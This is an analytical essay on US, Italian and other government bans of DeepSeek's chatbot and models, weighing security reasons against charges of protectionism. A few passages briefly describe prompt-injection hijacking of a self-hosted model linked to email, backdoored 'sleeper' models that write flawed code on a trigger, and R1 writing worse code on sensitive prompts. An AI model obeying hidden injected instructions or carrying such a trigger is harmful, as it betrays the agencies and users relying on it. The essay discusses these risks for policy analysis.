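Section 6604 gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including systems that contractors run for them, with exceptions for research and national security. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines the banned product as "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". That definition plainly covers the chatbot, but it is doubtful whether it covers an open-weight model on an agency's own computers. Section 1532, by contrast, applies to AI that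 DeepSeek developed, wherever it runs. Congress gave no findings about DeepSeek in Section 6604, so the ban adds nothing to the evidence.

Neither section applies to the ordinary systems of civilian agencies such as the Treasury or the Department of Agriculture. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) covered those systems in 2026 under an older law.

### How the supply chain law works

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives the US government a standing procedure for removing risky suppliers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it grew out of a 2017 directive in which the Department of Homeland Security barred agencies from using Kaspersky's products.

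The Act created a council chaired by an official from the White House budget office. The council's rules, published on GovInfo, list its other members as the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A case can begin with a referral from inside or outside government. The council reviews public and non-public information and recommends whether to exclude a supplier from new purchases, remove its products from existing systems, or both. The supplier receives notice and has 30 days to contest the recommendation.

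The decision then passes to DHS for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). A supplier can challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington, and the official who issued it must review it at least once a year.

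The government has also used this law against companies that are not Chinese. The first order under it, in 2025, was against Acronis, a Swiss software company. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, the Washington appeals court also read the Act broadly when it backed the Pentagon's removal of the American AI company Anthropic from its supply chain. The choice of this law is therefore weak evidence of hostility to Chinese AI in particular. But if courts read the Act broadly, an order can be lawful with little evidence behind it, so DHS's reasons need to be examined on their merits.

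### The order of July 2026

Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, issued the order against DeepSeek. It is dated 24 July 2026, but the government did not publish it in the Federal Register, its official journal, until 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the text.

Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates at once and take their products off lists of approved purchases. They must also remove from their systems DeepSeek's products, its affiliates' products, and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". National security systems and systems for the most closely held intelligence are exempt. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) puts the number of agencies at 102 and reports that none was publicly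 known to be using DeepSeek in its operations.

An agency can ask for an exception to keep a product within 60 days of the order. It must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to an essential function, and describe any other way to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, decides. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order was published. The agencies presumably had the order by then, but a contractor that first read it in October would have been too late to ask its agency to apply. Although DHS wants the threat removed immediately, it only encourages agencies to monitor their traffic and log unusual activity until removal is complete.

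Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that the order also applies to the government's prime contractors and subcontractors. Other businesses and private users are unaffected.

The DHS order has a section on the threats behind its decision, though Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) wrongly stated that DHS had not specified them. DHS argues there that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors", a phrase quoted in ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). DHS says that DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where the state has broad legal authority to access private companies' systems, and that the company collects personal information when people open an account and may track their devices. Prompts from government staff may carry sensitive data to China, where it "could produce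 actionable intelligence". DHS adds that the models may contain malicious software and that the iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities.

In these passages, DHS makes the legal-access argument and adds some technical concerns. It uses the words "may" and "could", and does not allege that China has obtained any federal data through DeepSeek.

The sources in the footnotes vary in strength. DeepSeek's privacy policy is good evidence of what data the company collects and where it stores it. NowSecure's audit is good evidence about the app as it was in February 2025, but DHS described the app's flaws in the present tense almost a year and a half later, and DeepSeek had fixed at least some weaknesses in its service in the meantime. The third source, a House committee report, is the most partisan. DHS's suggestion of malicious software in the models is the weakest point, because Protect AI had checked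 the official R1 files and found none. CAISI's results on hijacking would have supported a warning about the models much better, but Bot Mutiny does not list them among the sources. The council may also have seen non-public evidence that the footnotes would not cite.

On 8 September, after the order was dated but before it was published, the National Security Agency, the FBI and DHS's cybersecurity agency issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, meaning training their models on the outputs of American ones. DHS could not have cited the advisory in its July order, so the omission is not evidence either way about the department's motives.

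### A document in the app and a model on the agency's own servers

Suppose an employee of the Department of Agriculture pastes a draft contract into DeepSeek's app on a work phone and asks for a summary. DeepSeek already has the employee's email address or phone number from the account. The app sends the draft to DeepSeek, which stores it in China. A Chinese security agency could then demand the draft, and neither the employee nor the department would find out.

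Now suppose the department's technicians download an open-weight DeepSeek model, install it on the department's own servers and block those servers from contacting the internet. When the same employee pastes in the same draft, the model produces a summary without the text leaving the building, and DeepSeek receives no information about the employee.

| Risk named by DHS | Employee uses DeepSeek's app | Department runs the model itself |
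|---|---|---|
| Collection of personal data at sign-up | Yes | No, since nobody opens an account with DeepSeek |
| Tracking of users' devices | Yes | No |
| Transfer of prompts to China | Yes | No, as long as the servers cannot contact outside systems |
| Chinese legal access to stored data | Yes | No, since DeepSeek holds nothing to hand over |
| Flaws in the iPhone app | Yes, if the version still has them | No, since there is no app |
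| Malicious code or weaknesses in the model | Partly: the files run on DeepSeek's computers, but bad answers still reach the employee | Yes |

Five of the six risks disappear when the department runs the model itself. The sixth becomes more important because the department may connect the model to its email or databases. An outsider could then hijack the model with instructions hidden in a message. In CAISI's tests, such attacks worked far more often on DeepSeek's models than on American ones.

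A hidden fault in the model is harder to rule out. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that developers can train a model to write safe code until a certain cue appears in the prompt, and flawed code afterwards, and that ordinary safety training may fail to remove this behavior. A scan of the model's files for malicious software would not reveal it. CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote worse code when prompts mentioned Tibet, which looks a little like such a cue, though it may be an accident of training. A department could reasonably refuse to run DeepSeek's models for these reasons, but they concern the model's reliability rather than where the data goes.

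The same distinction applies to other companies' products. According to the press report that Slashdot reproduces, "developed using" might mean a product that sends requests to DeepSeek's models while it runs, or any program whose author once used DeepSeek to help write the code. The report also mentions gateways such as OpenRouter, which pass a customer's request to one of many AI models and might choose a DeepSeek model without the customer noticing.

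If a request goes to DeepSeek's own servers, the data goes to China and DHS's main argument applies in full. If an American cloud company hosts the model, the data stays with that company. If a programmer used DeepSeek last year to write part of a payroll program, the finished program sends DeepSeek nothing. To justify removing that program, DHS needs evidence that code written with DeepSeek's help is unsafe even after the normal checks. CrowdStrike's study offers some evidence, but the extra flaws it found in R1's code appeared when prompts included politically sensitive words, which are unlikely to come up in payroll work. An agency worried about unsafe code should test it, whichever model wrote it.

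DHS may have chosen broad wording because agencies cannot easily tell these cases apart. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as a major tracking problem. This is a practical reason for a broad rule, since a narrow one would depend on vendors knowing and disclosing where every request goes. But the same problem makes the broad rule hard to obey, because a vendor can check whether its product contacts DeepSeek today but may have no record of which AI model a programmer used two years ago.

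### The case for acting without proof

The bans on the hosted chatbot can be defended well without showing that China has read anyone's data. Such access is so hard to detect that a government waiting for proof would probably act only after the damage was done, and a leaked document cannot be recalled. The ban inconveniences staff very little, because they have other chatbots to choose from and, outside the Navy, remain free to use DeepSeek at home. When a possible loss is large and easy to avoid, even a modest probability justifies caution. Organisations normally decide what to allow on their computers this way, which explains why so many governments could act within days.

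The same argument applies to almost any online service whose operator a foreign state can compel to hand over data. American law also lets the authorities demand data from American companies, so a European ministry could use this reasoning against ChatGPT, as India's finance ministry more or less did. Governments that apply it only to China must also assume that China is more likely to use its powers against them or is less restrained by its courts. That assumption is plausible for Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and for the United States, but it is a judgment about China that no audit of DeepSeek's app could establish.

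Whether a ban is worthwhile also depends on the setting. A diplomat's cable deserves more caution than a question about spreadsheet formulas, although a single rule for all staff is easier to enforce. A university that loses access to open-weight models for research gives up more than an office that switches chatbots, which is presumably why Congress allowed research exceptions in both of its bans. DHS offers civilian agencies only the general exception, on request. The case for precaution is weakest for the payroll program in the example above, because no data goes to China, agencies can test for the risk from the code, and finding every such program could be expensive.

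## The charge of protectionism and the replies to it

China's government has complained about the bans since they began to spread. On 6 February 2025, after South Korean ministries had blocked the chatbot, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China opposed attempts to "overstretch the concept of national security" and to politicize trade and technology, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 6, 2025* (2025). The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 20, 2026* (2026) records almost the same answer about the American order. China's commerce ministry was harsher that day, calling the order "discriminatory" and accusing Washington of using national security "as a cover for suppression and containment", according to the state-run Global Times' *China slams US' ban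 of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026).

Guo also said that Beijing had never asked a company to "collect or store data against laws". That assurance does not cover demands that Chinese law allows, which are the concern of the legal-access argument, and it does not mention companies handing data over. Beijing is also inconsistent in its support for open markets. It blocks ChatGPT at home, and Global Times reports that it has proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export it bans or restricts. That inconsistency does not make it wrong about other governments' motives.

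### The case on each side

Some critics of the AI rivalry have no stake in DeepSeek. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, told a House committee that an AI "Cold War" benefits nobody, because people "figure out a way to do things differently, cheaper, and better", according to NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. She was objecting to the AI race as a whole more than to a rule about official phones.

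The public record supports the charge better than Beijing's statements do. DeepSeek had just led investors to "rethink" America's lead in AI (Lim, 2025, *South Korea’s government is the latest to block China’s DeepSeek*), and the first bans followed within days, mostly before anyone had published an inspection. NowSecure, whose audit DHS later cited, said the app's faults were not unique. Meanwhile, American politicians were describing DeepSeek as a threat to their country's technological lead. The 2026 order also covers products that send nothing to China, so companies selling them to federal agencies lose business for a reason that has little to do with where data goes.

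Defenders of the bans reply that DeepSeek's own conduct led to much of the action against it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary on privacy law, attributes the Italian ban to DeepSeek's "failure to engage with GDPR requirements". South Korea's response supports that reading. Lim reports that South Korean ministry officials were worried about how DeepSeek collected data, and the privacy regulator let the app return once the company had made changes. A regulator trying to shield Korean chatbots would have had little reason to let it return.

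The bans would also be a weak form of protection. They leave private use legal, and no agency covered by the American order was known to be using DeepSeek, so American competitors gained few customers directly. A ban can still damage a company's reputation with banks or foreign governments, though the damage is hard to measure.

Some American defenders of the restrictions accept that competition is part of the dispute and blame China for it. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argued in testimony to the House China committee that Chinese companies lack the capital, talent and chips to "directly compete with American AI developers" and steal from them instead (Mahmood 2026). If he is right, restricting these companies would be a response to unfair trade. That could justify sanctions or lawsuits, but it wouldn't show that DeepSeek's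 chatbot endangers an office's documents.

### How the Garante treated American companies

Judging by its record, the Garante has not been gentler with American companies, which suggests that it was not looking for a pretext to exclude a Chinese one.

| Company | First step | Company's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Temporary block of ChatGPT on 30 March 2023 | Offered to cooperate | Garante suspended the block on 11 April 2023 with conditions; a court annulled its later €15 million fine |
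| DeepSeek | Questions on 28 January 2025, definitive block two days later | Denied that the GDPR applied | Block still in force in March 2026; no known fine |
| Character.AI | Investigation on the Garante's own initiative | Named an EU representative late | €158,000 fine in July 2026 |
| Meta | Investigation from July 2025, after a consumer group's complaint | Changed the feature late and cooperated little | €805 million fine in November 2026 and an order to change the feature |

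The closest comparison is the Garante's block of ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, which followed press reports of a fault on 20 March (Garante Privacy, 2024). The Tribunale di Roma (2026), which later heard OpenAI's challenge, dates the first request for information to 4 April, five days after the block. OpenAI therefore seems to have had no time to explain itself before the block, whereas DeepSeek had two days.

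The cases then diverged. The Garante gave OpenAI a list of conditions, starting with a proper privacy policy (Chiara, 2025). Within weeks OpenAI had published one, let users keep their data out of training and introduced age checks. DeepSeek has also fixed some of its breaches, but its block remains, and there is no sign that the Garante gave it a similar list. A critic could fairly ask why. It is probably because OpenAI was negotiating while DeepSeek was denying that Italian regulators had any authority over it, though the Garante could have published conditions anyway.

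In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that the company had failed to report the data breach and had begun training its models without first identifying a legal basis. The Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. On 15 February 2024 the Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base, which made that regulator the lead authority. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the judge, Damiana Colla, held that any case without a final decision should have moved to Ireland. PPC Land emphasises that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

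The Garante pursued both companies, but it is left with an uncomfortable contrast because the American one no longer has to pay its fine and the Chinese one is still banned. OpenAI avoided the fine through a court challenge and its Irish office. DeepSeek's representative in Vienna is only a contact point, not an EU base. If DeepSeek opened a qualifying subsidiary in the EU, the Tribunale di Roma's reasoning suggests that Italy's unfinished investigation would have to move to the regulator in the subsidiary's country. OpenAI also told the court that the Garante had not properly justified applying the GDPR to it from ChatGPT's launch, a more modest version of DeepSeek's defence. The court did not rule on that point.

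Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the Garante fined Character.AI, an American service for chatting with invented characters, for naming an EU representative late, informing users poorly and doing too little to protect children. DeepSeek shares the first of these failings, so the Garante also enforces this seemingly minor requirement against American companies.

The Meta case shows how strict the Garante can be with a much larger company. According to imgpress' *Facebook* (2026), which carries the Garante's press release, Facebook's Android app had been reading photos and videos on users' phones to suggest posts without asking for specific consent, affecting about 20 million Italians. The case did not concern AI training, but the Garante held that access without valid consent was unlawful whether or not the data left the phone or anyone suffered harm. The Garante had not needed proof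 of misuse to act against DeepSeek either.

The Meta investigation took about 16 months and included a technical analysis, which DeepSeek did not get before its block. That is a reason to criticise the haste of the DeepSeek order, but nationality is unlikely to explain it, because Italy blocked ChatGPT even faster. These cases cannot rule out a bias against all non-European companies. Italy's competition authority settled with France's Mistral on the same basis as with DeepSeek, which is some evidence against such a bias, although a different authority ordered the DeepSeek block.

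### American rules for American chatbots

US institutions have restricted American chatbots too. According to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, the Navy later explained its January 2025 warning as a reminder of an existing rule against using any publicly available generative AI, including ChatGPT, for official work. This weakens the claim that the Navy singled out DeepSeek, although its original memo also warned against personal use.

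In April 2024 the US House of Representatives banned Microsoft's Copilot from its devices because congressional data might reach cloud services that the House had not approved, a concern similar to the one about DeepSeek's servers. In September 2025 the House announced that it would introduce Copilot with extra legal and data protections. Microsoft could solve the problem by offering safer terms, but DeepSeek cannot promise that Chinese law will never apply to data it holds in China.

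That difference justifies treating the hosted chatbots differently, but it doesn't explain why DHS also barred products that run DeepSeek's model on an American company's own servers. Those products give an agency much the same control over its data as Copilot's safer version does.

The fairest comparison would be with a chatbot from a third country, since American legal access does not pose the same risk to an American agency. France can also compel companies to hand over data, yet the United States has issued no similar order against the French company Mistral, so the American rule does depend on nationality. That is prudent if officials single out China because they expect espionage, but protectionist if they do so because they fear its competition, and American politicians have given both reasons.

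### "DeepSeek Unmasked"

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, a bipartisan April 2025 report from the House Select Committee on China, mixes the two most clearly. It called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security and made four findings.

The committee's first finding is that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a designated Chinese military company. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the committee relied on Feroot's research. DeepSeek states in its own policy that it stores data in China, so that part of the finding is beyond dispute. The part about China Mobile is much weaker, because Feroot never saw any data go to the company.

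The committee also found that DeepSeek alters its answers to fit Communist Party propaganda. The Taipei Times (2025) reports the committee's figure as "up to 85 percent" of responses altered or suppressed. This figure can be plausible only for politically sensitive subjects such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights, since most people ask chatbots about other things. CAISI's later tests support the general finding. Censorship is a good reason for a foreign ministry not to rely on DeepSeek for a briefing on Taiwan, but it is not a privacy violation.

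The committee's third finding is that DeepSeek "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to copy American models. The committee cited testimony from OpenAI, and the law firm Mintz (2025) describes American companies as highly confident that DeepSeek had copied them. These companies compete with DeepSeek, but they are also the best-placed witnesses because they can see which accounts send suspicious numbers of questions. Even if they are right, the copying harms the companies and does not make an office worker's data less safe.

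In its last finding, the committee said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips "currently restricted from export" to China. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) puts the total at 60,000. Owning chips that are restricted now does not prove that DeepSeek broke the law when it bought them, because Nvidia designed some of its chips to comply with the rules in force when it sold them. Washington restricted one of these, the H20, only in the week of the report.

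Only one of the four findings is about users' data, and the policies the committee proposed focus even more on competition. Its two recommendations were to expand and better enforce export controls while addressing the risks of Chinese models, and to prepare for "strategic surprise" in AI. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* describes the aim as slowing down companies like DeepSeek. Gizmodo reports that the committee also proposed that federal agencies and contractors stop buying Chinese models, which is roughly what the 2026 order did for DeepSeek. DHS cited a House committee report on DeepSeek, almost certainly this one, so DHS's evidence came partly from politicians who openly wanted to hold the company back.

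It may be more accurate to call this strategic rivalry than protectionism. Export controls cut off a competitor's supplies, whereas protectionism keeps its products out. Export controls can also be expensive for American business. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion that quarter from the new limits on the H20, and a government concerned only with its companies' profits would be unlikely to impose them. Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying* says that both the Biden and Trump administrations used such controls to maintain American dominance in AI. That aim is closer to the "containment" that China's commerce ministry complains about than to protectionism.

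The House Select Committee on China (2026) later dropped the words "highly likely" and wrote in a letter to the commerce secretary that DeepSeek "steals intellectual property". It also cited research by the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, into Chinese military purchasing records. A proven partnership with the Chinese military would be a serious security concern, but military use alone does not show that the company was involved, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

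### OpenAI's submission

On 13 March 2025, a month before the committee reported, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan. It called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", compared it to Huawei and warned that the Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models. It also proposed that the countries with the easiest access to American chips should ban Chinese equipment and models that violate users' privacy or create security risks.

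OpenAI stood to gain from the proposed ban across allied countries, which would have removed a cheap competitor from its best markets. DeepSeek was giving away something close to a product that OpenAI sold. After the proposal drew criticism, a spokesperson said that the company did not want to stop people using models like DeepSeek. The spokesperson said the aim was to let more countries buy American computing power if their data centres avoided risky Chinese technology. This is narrower than a general ban, although a country that accepted the offer would still have had to exclude some Chinese products.

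The claim of state control went beyond the public evidence. The House committee pointed to links between the hedge fund of DeepSeek's founder and state-linked research laboratories, which do not establish control. OpenAI's warning about privacy applies much more to the hosted chatbot than to a model that a French company runs in France. In the same submission, OpenAI asked for the freedom to train its own models on copyrighted works, which weakens its moral complaint about DeepSeek learning from ChatGPT. That request doesn't settle the legal complaint, because copying a book and breaking a service's terms of use raise different legal questions.

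There is no public evidence that OpenAI's submission caused any of the bans. Many governments, including those of Italy, Taiwan and Australia, had acted before OpenAI wrote it. The submission is better evidence of how American companies hoped to use the security argument than of why those governments accepted it.

### The distillation advisory

By September 2026 the complaint about distillation had official backing. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) wrote that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the agencies, the companies sent huge numbers of questions through resellers and shared subscriptions, which hide who is asking, and trained new models on the answers.

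The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to its scale, the evasion of controls and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. The harm is largely commercial, since one company spends heavily on research and another gets some of the benefit cheaply. The agencies' three immediate recommendations are all for American AI companies, which they advise to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers sent to those accounts and share information with one another.

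The agencies' warning of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership" also concerns security, because a state that depends on its lead in AI for defence or intelligence has a reason to protect it. Distillation could also give other models abilities that American companies restrict, without those companies' safeguards. But neither point affects whether an official can safely paste a document into DeepSeek's app, the main concern behind the device bans.

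The dates in the section on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 appeared in January 2025, before any of the four Claude models named. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 later that year, so the agencies may have meant the newer versions and given the wrong end date. The errors don't disprove the accusation, but they are a reason for caution about its details. DeepSeek's researchers have denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI.

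### Mixed motives and selective rules

A security finding can be true even if the company reporting it has a commercial motive. Wiz sells cloud security and still found an open database, and OpenAI could be right about distillation while profiting from the accusation. Such claims are more credible when someone without the same interest has confirmed them. DeepSeek admitted the undisclosed transfers to Volcano Engine to the Korean regulator, but nobody has confirmed in the same way that data went to China Mobile.

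However, a rule can be unfair even when it is based on a true finding. If many apps use weak encryption and a government removes only the Chinese one, accurate evidence about that app does not refute the charge of protectionism. The government needs either to apply the same standard to the other apps or to explain why the flaw is more dangerous in this one. For DeepSeek's hosted chatbot, it can cite Chinese law as the reason. An office can fairly bar DeepSeek's open-weight model if the model fails a security test required of every supplier, but not if it bars the model untested while buying similar American ones, even if a later test would have justified the decision.
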